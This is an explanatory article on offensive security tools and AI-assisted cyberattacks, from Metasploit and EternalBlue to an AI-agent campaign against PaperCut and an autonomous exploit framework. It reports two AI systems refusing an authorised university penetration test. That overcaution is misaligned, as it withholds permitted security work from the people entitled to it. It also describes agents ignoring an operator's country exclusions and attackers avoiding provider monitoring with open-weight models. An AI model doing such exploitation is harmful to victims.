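# Offensive security tools in AI-assisted attacks

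## How an intrusion works and what offensive tools do

Offensive security tools are programs that find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security professionals run them to learn what an attacker could do to a network, and attackers run many of the same programs to break in, which is why the field calls them dual-use. The *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in 2018 with its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes their users as skilled testers, hostile states, organised criminals and amateurs. The agencies observed that even the most sophisticated groups rely on common public tools.

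A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Known vulnerabilities have a public catalogue number, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a payload is the code that runs on the target once the exploit works. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet. An n-day is one that the vendor has disclosed and patched, but that still affects every system whose owner has not installed the update.

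### An intrusion at an invented company

Tarnfield Freight is a fictional company with a network typical of a medium-sized firm. It has a website, a portal where customers track deliveries, a payroll server, some shared drives and three hundred Windows computers. An intruder wants the customer records.

The intrusion begins with reconnaissance. The intruder reads the company's public pages and runs a scanner, a program that tries large numbers of network addresses and lists which machines answer and what software they appear to run. Tarnfield's administrators should run one too, since scanning helps firms find forgotten servers and missed updates. The intruder's scan shows that the customer portal has a known flaw. The vendor released a patch six weeks ago, but nobody at Tarnfield installed it, so the flaw is an n-day.

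An intruder can get in with an exploit framework, a library of exploits and payloads that users can combine without writing either. Metasploit, public since 2003, is the best known. A payload generator, often part of the same package, produces a payload that suits the target machine. Testers need both tools because a scanner reports only that a flaw is probably there, while a working exploit shows whether the flaw can do damage and therefore which repairs are urgent. Intruders also get in without exploits. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) list stolen passwords, phishing and misconfigured systems alongside unpatched flaws as the usual causes of real breaches.

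The payload then opens a channel back to the intruder. This channel and the software an operator uses to direct compromised machines are together called command and control. Cobalt Strike, which its maker licenses to security firms, is a prominent example of the software. Testing teams use such software to imitate a patient attacker over days or weeks, so that the client's staff can practise detecting one. Everything the intruder does after the channel opens is called post-exploitation.

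The portal runs under an account with few rights, so the intruder looks for the credentials of an account with more. The standard tool for this is Mimikatz, a program created by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy in 2007 that extracts Windows passwords from a computer's memory. Delpy had noticed that Windows kept an encrypted copy of a user's password in memory next to the key for decrypting it, and he reported this to Microsoft in 2011. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already need control of the machine. That was true, but passwords taken from one machine could open many others. Delpy released the program that May. By September intruders had used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, and DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month. Delpy later published the source code so that defenders could learn from it.

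The five agencies wrote that Mimikatz was not originally a hacking tool. In its entry *Mimikatz* (2017, last revised in May 2026), the American non-profit MITRE still labels the program a "tool" and describes it as useful for testing network security. The entry lists 52 groups that have used it in attacks, including state espionage units and ransomware gangs.

With an administrator's password, Tarnfield's intruder can log in to the payroll server and then the file server much as an employee would. Security staff call this lateral movement, and there are frameworks for it. One of them, PowerShell Empire, began in 2015 as a legitimate testing tool, but by 2018 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners were reporting that it was increasingly popular with hostile states and organised criminals. Finally, the intruder gathers the customer records and copies them out, which takes little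 more than ordinary compression and file-transfer software. A tester would normally stop after proving that they could reach the records.

Real intrusions can follow this order closely. In *Mimikatz*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, investigators describe an intruder who entered an American local government's network through a supplier, extracted passwords with Mimikatz, took over administrator accounts, moved between machines and stole files from shared drives. The local government had asked for help because of antivirus and network-scanning alerts.

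Intruders try to avoid such alerts through defence evasion, which means anything they do to keep security software and staff from noticing or stopping them. They worry most about endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour and can block it. A tester may also practise evasion, because a client that has paid for EDR wants to know what it misses.

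### ATT&CK, the common vocabulary

Most defenders compare intrusions using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE (2026) describes as a common language grounded in real-world observations. Its top level consists of tactics, which MITRE defines as the "why" of an action. Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration are all tactics, and each matches something that happened at Tarnfield. Techniques are the particular ways of reaching each of these goals. Version 20, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. It also adds techniques that involve AI. An older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into a chain of seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". Some AI researchers still prefer it because a chain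 shows where an attacker can get stuck.

MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in ATT&CK version 19 on 28 April 2026, according to its April *Updates* (2026). The old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques with little in common, according to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*. An intruder using stealth leaves the security software running and tries to look like a normal user, so defenders have to find odd behaviour in intact records. An intruder who impairs defences breaks the software or stops it from detecting activity, which makes the records themselves suspect.

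Research from before the split uses the older name, including the largest public dataset on attackers' use of AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three staff of the AI company Anthropic, maps the activity of 832 accounts onto version 18. Anthropic had banned all of these accounts from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Defence evasion in the old sense appeared in 84.4% of them. Both halves of it seem to have been common, as 64.7% of the accounts sought help with disguising files or information and 54.9% with impairing defences.

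### What separates a test from a crime

A penetration test is an attack on a system, carried out with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Every step of the Tarnfield intrusion before the theft could appear in a penetration test. A test differs from an intrusion because the owner has consented, the owner and tester have agreed which systems are in scope and which actions are off limits, and the tester reports any weaknesses so that the owner can fix them.

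The study by Lin and colleagues describes these arrangements in unusual detail. The researchers had both humans and AI systems test a working university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals took part, for $2,000 each. They consented to screen recording and kept to 12 defined sections of the network. The university's disclosure policy protected them if they followed its rules, which forbade destructive or badly disruptive acts. This ban was sensible because even a large scan can slow a service as a deliberate flood of traffic would. A researcher watched the AI systems and could end the session at any time, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network's logs. The human participants found 49 distinct vulnerabilities in total, and the researchers worked with IT staff to patch what the tests uncovered.

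None of this is visible in the software. Participants worked on Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers in an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 also used it. A model asked to help with a test has much the same difficulty as an observer who sees only the tool. Two of the AI systems in the university study, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to take part although the owner had authorised everything. AI companies use refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans to limit what users can do with a model, and these safeguards therefore rest partly on guesses about who is asking and why.

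### What an AI agent adds

In the Tarnfield story, exploit frameworks had already removed the need to write the exploit, but a person still had to decide what to do between one tool and the next. Someone had to recognise the portal as the promising target in the scanner's long list, pick an exploit, work out why the first attempt failed and try another.

An AI agent, a language model that plans, runs tools and acts on the results over many steps, takes over some of that judgement. An agentic penetration-testing framework is software that connects language models to security tools so that agents can carry out a test or an attack. Attackers have used one such framework, ARTEX. ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built for their study, has the usual design. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once in the trial, and a separate module checks whether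 each finding is real before submitting it.

The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven findings were valid, but it raised more false alarms than most of the humans, and the agents struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. The models were from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, but the comparison between frameworks is less dated. The same model, GPT-5, outscored half of the human participants when it ran in ARTEMIS, two participants in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a simpler framework called CyAgent. Much of what an agent can do evidently depends on the software around the model, which an attacker can build or download.

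Guru and colleagues came to a similar view by studying 832 banned accounts. The espionage group received the maximum score on their risk scale, even though several low-risk accounts used more ATT&CK techniques than its 30. It stood out because Claude ran the tools itself, reasoned about the results and linked the stages together. Few of the banned accounts got that far. Of the 832, 560 used AI to develop malware, which is preparation, and only 54 used it for lateral movement inside a network.

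### Four costs

An attacker needs skill, time and money, and risks being caught. Tools and models matter to security to the extent that they reduce one or more of these, and an analysis of each case should identify which. Researchers use the term uplift for how much better, faster or more cheaply someone performs with a tool than without it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) made a similar idea the basis of Google DeepMind's approach to testing in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it sharply reduces the skill, time or money needed for stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or reserved for experts. On that view, a model's score on a hacking puzzle is of little use until someone shows which stage of a real attack the model makes easier, faster or cheaper.

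Frameworks such as Metasploit first lowered the skill needed for an intrusion, and there is some evidence that AI models lower it further. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reprints Anthropic's finding that the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using many techniques used to be a sign of expertise, but it barely distinguishes skilled from unskilled users among these accounts. However, the dataset contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, and asking a model for help with a technique does not mean the user succeeded at it.

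*The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a literature review, reports that the benefit researchers cite most often is saving time. Speed can decide whether an attack is possible at all. An attacker who needs only an afternoon to turn a published flaw into a working exploit will finish before Tarnfield installs the patch, but if the work takes three months, even Tarnfield may have installed it by then. Rodriguez and colleagues say automation would save a lot of labour in discovering zero-days, which can take an expert months.

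Published figures suggest that AI agents cost less than human testers. Lin and colleagues put certain versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester. Two other studies used GOAD, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks). In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of GOAD's five machines for about $28.50. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), full runs with an agentic framework cost $72 to $112, against an estimated $1,200 to $2,400 for a hypothetical junior tester billing $150 an hour. At the $60 rate from Lin and colleagues' study, the tester would cost $480 to $960, or 4 to 9 times as much as the most expensive run, rather than 10 to 21 times. GOAD is also vulnerable by design, which makes the agents' results look better.

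The risk of being caught is the hardest of the four to measure, and it may move in the opposite direction from the others. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* describes human testers as more discreet and strategic in their probing. An agent that quickly tries everything gives EDR more activity to detect. Public tools have a related drawback because defenders can study them too. The five agencies' report describes a British energy company that discovered an intruder in 2018 from the traffic PowerShell Empire generated. The provider of a commercial model can also watch an attacker's requests and close the account, as Anthropic did 832 times in the cases it analysed. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by using private hardware to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

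## Metasploit: exploits and payloads in a public framework

In 2003 H. D. Moore was a penetration tester at a small security firm. His team depended on exploits that strangers had posted online, and few of them worked without changes. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes code that worked on only one version of its target, came with no guidance on adapting it and carried an obsolete payload. Testers also couldn't be sure what a stranger's code would do to a client's network. Moore's managers told him there was no time to build something better, so he did it at night.

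HD Moore announced the program on 6 October 2003 in *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*, a post to a mailing list for penetration testers. The program had 11 exploits, and most people who responded thought it was either a terrible idea or poorly made. A programmer known as spoonm, who sent one especially harsh email, became the second developer. Together they rewrote everything for version 2.0, released in April 2004 with 19 exploits and 27 payloads. Experienced exploit writers then dismissed it as a toy for people who could not write their own exploits.

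Version 3.0, another full rewrite, took eighteen months. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* (2007) lists 177 exploits and 104 payloads. During the rewrite, the developers noticed that a security company was selling a product with almost the same exploits as version 2 and had contributed nothing back. They tightened the licence, then loosened it in 2008 so that anyone could copy, change or sell the code. By then the other two core developers had left and Moore needed volunteers. Under the new terms, volunteers would keep access to their own work.

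Rapid7, which sold a vulnerability scanner, bought the project in October 2009. Moore promised in *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that it would remain open source, and it has, although Rapid7 also sells a paid edition. In an interview for Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), he said Metasploit had about 33,000 users at the time of the sale and 200,000 to 300,000 a month within a year or two. The two figures were counted differently, so the growth is only roughly tenfold. The number of contributors rose from 17 in 2009 to about 150 in 2014, according to Rapid7 (2014). Metasploit reached 1,000 exploits in December 2012, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012).

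Metasploit is still growing. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* counts 139 new modules (the framework's separate parts) and 66 contributors, 41 of them new. The framework now has more than 2,000 exploits. Rapid7 released version 6.5.9 on 5 November 2026.

### Interchangeable parts

Before Metasploit, an exploit usually came with a payload chosen by its author. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Metasploit* explains that a user who wanted a different payload had to change the source code. The podcaster Jack Rhysider, who interviewed Moore in 2022, compares the exploit to a needle and the payload to what is in the syringe. Moore's design gave exploits and payloads a common interface, so developers could write the code that gets into a system separately from the code that runs afterwards.

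The 177 exploits and 104 payloads that volunteers had written could form up to 18,408 pairs. The real number was lower, since a payload for Windows doesn't work on a Linux machine. A new exploit or payload could be used immediately with every compatible counterpart already in the framework.

This made only one stage of an intrusion easier. The framework also does not normally supply zero-days, since most of its exploits target flaws that are already public.

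Testers also use payload generators without an exploit, because many intrusions begin without exploiting a software flaw. A client may want to know what would happen if an employee opened a malicious attachment, or whether its EDR software would raise an alert and its staff would respond. The tester needs a harmless payload that behaves predictably and that the tester can remove afterwards. Metasploit's source code is public, so the tester can check these properties before the test starts.

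The same openness makes standard payloads easy to recognise. Security companies can install the framework, study what it produces and write signatures, which are patterns that detection software looks for. The command-and-control servers that direct the payloads can also be easy to identify. *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021), from the security company Recorded Future, describes internet scans that identified many command-and-control servers because their operators had left the default settings in place. If a client's defences miss a standard payload, they have a serious weakness, because these payloads are among the best-studied malicious programs in the world.

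### Exploit kits and ExploitDB

Exploit kits, like Metasploit, let people use exploits they could not have written. Criminals began selling them in 2006, with WebAttacker and MPack among the first. A kit runs on a web server and attacks people who visit an infected page. It checks each visitor's browser for flaws, selects an exploit and delivers the customer's malware. Kit customers needed even less skill than Metasploit users because they did not have to choose a target or an exploit, but they had to pay and depended on the people who ran the kits. Blackhole, which customers could rent or buy from 2010, was a leading means of spreading malware until late 2013, when Russian police arrested its makers and its use fell sharply. Exploit kits have become less common since 2017, partly because of arrests and partly because browsers became harder to exploit.

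ExploitDB, at the other extreme, is a free archive of exploit code that a hacker group called milw0rm started in 2004 and the training company OffSec now maintains. By 2023 it had about 45,000 entries from more than 9,000 authors. The entries show how flaws work, but each stands alone, so the user has to read it, judge whether it is safe and often adapt it, which is the work Moore had grown tired of.

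*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared the flaws in ExploitDB and in black-market kits with those that the security company Symantec had seen in attacks. A flaw's presence in ExploitDB was a poor guide to whether anyone was attacking it, but the flaws in the kits did turn up in attacks. This makes sense, because a kit's customers expect working break-ins, whereas someone may contribute to an archive for credit, for practice or out of curiosity.

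### The dispute over publication

Moore's project terrified his employer, which served mainly credit unions and feared liability if a criminal used an exploit that one of its staff had published. Moore told Rhysider that software vendors pressed the firm to silence him and that Microsoft threatened to end its partnership with the firm. Criminals were also angry, because he was giving away exploits they had kept to themselves.

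One of these attackers tried to break into a server at Moore's firm through an unknown flaw in Samba, a file-sharing program. The attempt crashed the machine, and Moore recovered the exploit from recordings of the network traffic. He reported the flaw to Samba's developers and published his own, better version of the exploit. Until then, only the attackers had been able to exploit the flaw. Now the developers could fix it and administrators could test their servers, but any other criminal could use the exploit too.

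Moore's main argument for publication, which he made on The Decibel Podcast, is that vendors wanted to set the rules for disclosing flaws, and that wide publication was the only way to make them take security seriously. In 2006, when he and some friends had several hundred unfixed browser flaws, they published one a day for a month. He told Rhysider that same-day publication is the fastest way to get a flaw fixed: "Whether it's responsible or not, it's effective." Rhysider disagreed because users can do little to protect themselves before a fix is available. He thought publication was justified only after a vendor had been given plenty of time and failed to act.

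*Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) adds the argument that public tools teach defenders what attacks look like, keep testers' equipment current and bring newcomers into a profession that is short of staff. Opponents, in Litvak's summary, argue that publication arms attackers for free and wastes a chance to make them pay for development. The argument about cost is stronger, because a capable espionage unit could write its own tools. Free ones may not give it any new ability, but they save it money and time that it can spend on more victims. Recorded Future likewise reports that elite groups use public tools to cut costs, as testers do. A company that sells such tools can vet its buyers and may face export controls, but nobody screens the people who download a free one.

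Much of the disagreement comes from treating a fix as a single event, when a vendor has to write a patch and then every customer has to install it. Moore's experience concerns vendors, who may well hurry when an exploit is public, but customers may not. The EternalBlue attacks of 2017 spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released two months earlier.

### What the counts of attacks show

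Litvak wrote that there was very little evidence for either side, and set out to collect some. He built a program that turned the code of dozens of public libraries into searchable patterns, then searched a malware database for them. According to *The OST map*, his conference summary, the database held millions of samples. Information Security Buzz (2020) says the study covered 129 tools, and PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that attackers most often adopted remote-access programs and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. The users ranged from petty criminals to state groups. Litvak also showed that copying public code can make malware easier to detect, since defenders who know the code can write signatures for it and find malware that nobody had noticed.

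Recorded Future found more than 10,000 command-and-control servers in 2020, across over 80 families of software. Open-source tools accounted for more than 40% of the detections. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports 1,122 Metasploit servers, about a tenth of the total. Some of these servers belonged to authorized testers, and the scan could not always distinguish them from attackers' servers. Public tools have also appeared in AI-assisted attacks. The May 2026 revision of MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) cites one, a breach of Mexican government systems.

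These studies establish that attackers like public tools. They cannot establish how many attacks would have failed without them.

The largest study of exploit code comes from the group behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free service that estimates how likely each known flaw is to be attacked in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared all 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022 with six and a half years of records from networks of attack sensors. The sensors had recorded attempts against 12,243 of the flaws, or 6.4%. Public exploit code existed for 24,133, mostly in ExploitDB, so at least 49% of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks.

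Metasploit had modules for only 1,905 of the flaws. In December 2022 alone, sensors recorded attempts to exploit 60.5% of the flaws with a module, compared with about 4% of all CVEs. But flaws with a module made up only 14.9% of those attacked that month.

Metasploit's contributors prefer important flaws, and sometimes write a module because attacks have already begun, so the 60.5% does not isolate the effect of publication. The sensors counted failed attempts as well as successful ones and could not separate attackers from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity. The sensors also mostly recognise attacks for which somebody has written a signature, which is easier when the exploit is public.

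More recent figures use confirmed attacks, a stricter measure. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Across his four groups of software makers combined, about 4.5% of the flaws had public exploit code by late October 2026 and about 1.6% had been exploited. He calls the two "only loosely linked", because many published exploits are never used in attacks and many attackers use code that is never published. Among the 13 large organisations at the centre of his study, 57% of the exploited flaws were already under attack when they became public, so exploits published later cannot have started those attacks.

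Mosk's study also contains something close to an experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave these organisations, most of them large American technology firms, early access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. They then disclosed many more flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number exploited within three months did not change measurably. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws, so more exploit code does not necessarily lead to more attacks. This is the best evidence against the simplest argument for not publishing exploits, which is that more public exploit code means more attacks. However, the data include so few successful attacks that Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate increase, and AI agents may give attackers more capacity in future.

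Timing seems to matter more than volume. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) looked at 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. It compared the share of organisations that had fixed each flaw with the spread of attacks from the first organisation to detect one to the last. Attackers were ahead for about nine of the 15 months covered, and for twelve when exploit code came out before the patch. *Prioritization to Prediction v7* found that defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came out before the exploit code.

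*Responsible Exposure?* (2020), a Kenna Security press release about the study of 473 flaws it ran with Cyentia, says attackers gain an average of 47 days from an early exploit. It also says early release did not make companies fix the flaw with any urgency, which is evidence against the claim that publication forces patching, at least by customers. But Duo Security, reporting on the same research, suggested that defenders may be able to detect the attacks only because exploit code is released. If so, some of the apparent surge after publication consists of attacks that were already happening unseen. The figures still support waiting for a patch before publishing an exploit. They give much less reason to suppress exploits for flaws that vendors have already fixed.

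### Criminal law on making and sharing tools

Legislators faced the same problem as Moore's employer, since a ban on programs that can break into computers would also ban the ones testers need. Most have therefore made the offence depend on purpose or intent.

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, the oldest international treaty on cybercrime, requires member states to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. It applies only if the accused acted without right and intended the program to be used for such a crime. It exempts authorised testing and the defence of computer systems. States may opt out of most of the article, but not the part on selling or distributing stolen passwords.

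Section 3A of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act, added by a 2006 law and in force since 2008, makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending that it be used in computer crime, or to obtain one for that purpose. It is also an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used this way, which is a lower bar than intent. This worried security researchers, since anyone who publishes an exploit framework knows that some of its users will be criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance offers some reassurance. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and has a substantial body of lawful users. But the guidance does not change the statute, and the maximum sentence is two years.

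Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare the theft or interception of data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. This wording caused alarm because dual-use programs have more than one purpose. The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected their complaints as inadmissible in May 2009 because the section did not threaten their work. The court held that a program's suitability for crime is not enough, and that the section applies only if the program was written or altered with criminal use in mind and that intention is outwardly visible.

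An exploit kit and Metasploit may contain an exploit for the same flaw but be treated very differently in court. A prosecutor can point to a kit's advertisements on criminal forums, its prices and its customers, whereas Metasploit has a publicly known owner, open development and a large profession that relies on it. Metasploit's open and professional use protects the people who write and distribute it, but not everyone who downloads it. In Britain, someone who obtains a copy in order to attack Tarnfield Freight commits an offence even if the attack never takes place.

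## EternalBlue and PaperCut: how known flaws become mass attacks

Some of the most damaging attacks on record have exploited known flaws, which are Metasploit's usual targets. In 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, an exploit built by American intelligence, to spread malware to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. In 2026 an attacker used AI agents to build an exploit for PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, and broke into hundreds of organisations within a week of the first public warning.

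### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It wrote an exploit, EternalBlue, for its own operations and kept both secret, including from Microsoft. Microsoft eventually learned of the flaw and released a patch on 14 March 2017 for every version of Windows it still supported. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which it had apparently stolen from the NSA, along with a backdoor called DoublePulsar.

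Attackers began using the leaked tools almost at once. By 21 April researchers had reported tens of thousands of computers with DoublePulsar installed, and four days later some estimates reached several hundred thousand. On 9 May the security company RiskSense published code for penetration testers to try EternalBlue on unpatched systems.

WannaCry appeared three days later, on 12 May. It combined ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, with a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human help. It reached more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. It might have reached many more, but within about seven hours the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in its code. The program was written to stop if it could connect to that address. Damage estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. The attackers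 had collected only about $131,000 in ransoms by mid-June. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread inside their networks with EternalBlue and with passwords it extracted from memory, much as Mimikatz does. The passwords also worked on machines patched against EternalBlue, so a single unpatched computer could endanger an otherwise up-to-date network.

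When WannaCry struck, a free patch had been available for 59 days, but most victims had not installed it. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, found that 98% of the affected computers ran Windows 7. Less than 0.1% ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, although many people blamed the damage on hospitals and factories still using it. Another company, Kryptos Logic, found that the worm tended to crash XP machines rather than infect them. Large organisations often delay patching because an update can break other software, because some machines cannot easily be restarted, or because nobody has a complete list of the machines. A worm makes such delays especially dangerous because each infected computer attacks others, including some that an outsider could not reach from the internet. In August 2018, 17 months after the patch, a WannaCry variant infected 10,000 machines at the chip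 maker TSMC and shut several of its factories.

The leak mainly reduced the skill and money needed for an attack. Writing EternalBlue had taken the resources of an intelligence agency, but after 14 April anyone could download it.

### PaperCut, August 2026

According to Greig's *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (2026), PaperCut's customers include universities, companies and governments. On 27 August the Australian company warned that attackers were breaking into customers' servers, and told customers to block access from untrusted internet addresses immediately. The attackers had combined two zero-days to take control of servers without logging in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), a university's security team helped the company reproduce the attack, and the company released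 patches on 28 August and a second, stronger set later that day. Outside researchers still found ways around the patches.

These first attacks may have been few. The security company Huntress found evidence of them in only two of its customers' networks, and activity there was limited. The intruders installed ordinary remote-access software on the servers, which could let them return even after the owner had patched the flaws. Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47% ran versions too old to have a patch, so their owners could not patch without upgrading first.

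GreyNoise (2026), a company whose sensors attract attackers so that it can study them, tracked the mass campaign that came next. A probably Russian-speaking attacker began work on 31 August, using Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At 14:44 UTC the workspace was empty. The attacker downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the program from before and after the patch. By 18:39 the new exploit had worked on a real server in Australia, and by 21:00 the attacker had administrator control of that victim's whole network. In between, the attacker also built a small imitation of a company network for practice.

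Hundreds of agents launched the main attack at 08:30 the next morning. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September the campaign had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the installations were in education, which probably reflects who buys the software.

The attacker harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 installations but took administrator control of the entire network at only 12 organisations. Those 12 takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes each. The attacker left many other victims alone after the first break-in, so these figures don't give a clean failure rate. GreyNoise saw a web firewall stop the attack on at least one target and concludes that ordinary security measures still work against agents.

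A person remained involved. At 16:04 on the first day, for example, the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue. The attacker also gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but they did not reliably follow it. GreyNoise's counts show 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes what may be the same operation, reconstructed from files on a server the operator had left exposed. Those files record completed work, failures, planned next steps and the moments when the user interrupted the agent.

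AI mainly saved this attacker time and labour. A skilled team could have built the same exploit but would have struggled to work on hundreds of networks at once.

### Why the two intervals are hard to compare

WannaCry came two months after Microsoft released its patch. In the PaperCut case, the attacker started work in the afternoon four days after the company's first warning, which came a day before its patch, and the main attack followed on the fifth day. These intervals don't show that the time from a known flaw to a mass attack fell from two months to four days, because they start and end at different kinds of events. Criminals' access to an exploit also differed at the start. When Microsoft released its patch, the only known exploit belonged to an intelligence agency, and criminals got a copy only through a leak. Criminals were already using an exploit when PaperCut issued its warning.

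The table measures time from the same events in both cases. In the second row, the time for PaperCut starts when the campaign's own exploit first worked on a real target.

| Interval | EternalBlue and WannaCry | PaperCut campaign |
|---|---|---|
| From the patch to the mass attack | 59 days | 4 days |
| From a working exploit in outsiders' hands to the mass attack | 28 days | About 14 hours |

The 2026 interval is shorter on both measures, but AI may not explain the whole difference. WannaCry's makers had a finished exploit for four weeks and may have spent that time building the worm or waiting. Others used the leaked tools on tens of thousands of machines within a week. The PaperCut attacker had to build an exploit but did not need it to spread by itself, because an internet scanning service could supply a list of targets.

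The first row matters most for defenders. A company that installed every patch within six weeks would have been safe from WannaCry with more than two weeks to spare, but its PaperCut server would have stayed vulnerable for more than a month after the mass attack.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

To fix a flaw, a vendor has to change the code that contains it. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, and the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens this to a game of spot the difference. Keeping the announcement vague doesn't prevent the comparison, because the vendor still has to give customers the new code.

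After finding the changed lines, the analyst has to recognise the relevant change, since an update may contain many that have nothing to do with security. The analyst then has to work out what the old code did wrong, find how an outsider could reach it, and write an exploit that works reliably. This used to be slow, specialised work.

Exploiting a known flaw, or n-day, suits language models because there is relatively little to read. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026), Google says a model working on an n-day can concentrate on the versions of the code, the release notes, published research and sample exploits. A search for zero-days has to cover much more material and may find nothing. An agent working on an n-day can also test its exploits on an unpatched copy of the program, where a failed attempt often produces an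 error that helps with the next one. The PaperCut attacker used a practice network for this kind of testing.

Models can help with zero-days too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. One clue to AI's involvement was an invented severity score in the code. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google worked with the affected vendor and may have prevented the attack.

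Software that a vendor runs on its own servers largely avoids the problem because the vendor can update every copy itself. Cloud companies routinely fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). PaperCut also sells a cloud version, but the August attacks targeted the products that customers install and maintain themselves.

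### exploit_agent: from patch to attack without a person

In mid-November 2026 Google described a system that could choose a flaw and start an attack by itself, whereas in the PaperCut campaign someone had done both. Google's analysts had found the framework, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The framework was connected to several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running on the operator's own hardware. It continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after security updates, looked for the flaw behind each fix, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

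The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One comment described the project as a "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying it out. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into real organisations, but it does not show how many of those break-ins came from exploit_agent or how often its exploits failed.

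This seems to contradict Google's September report, published only two months earlier, which said the company had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In the closest case in that report, agents ran the scanning, fixed errors and helped to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, but the attacker had first broken into a company's cloud account and written the agents' instructions.

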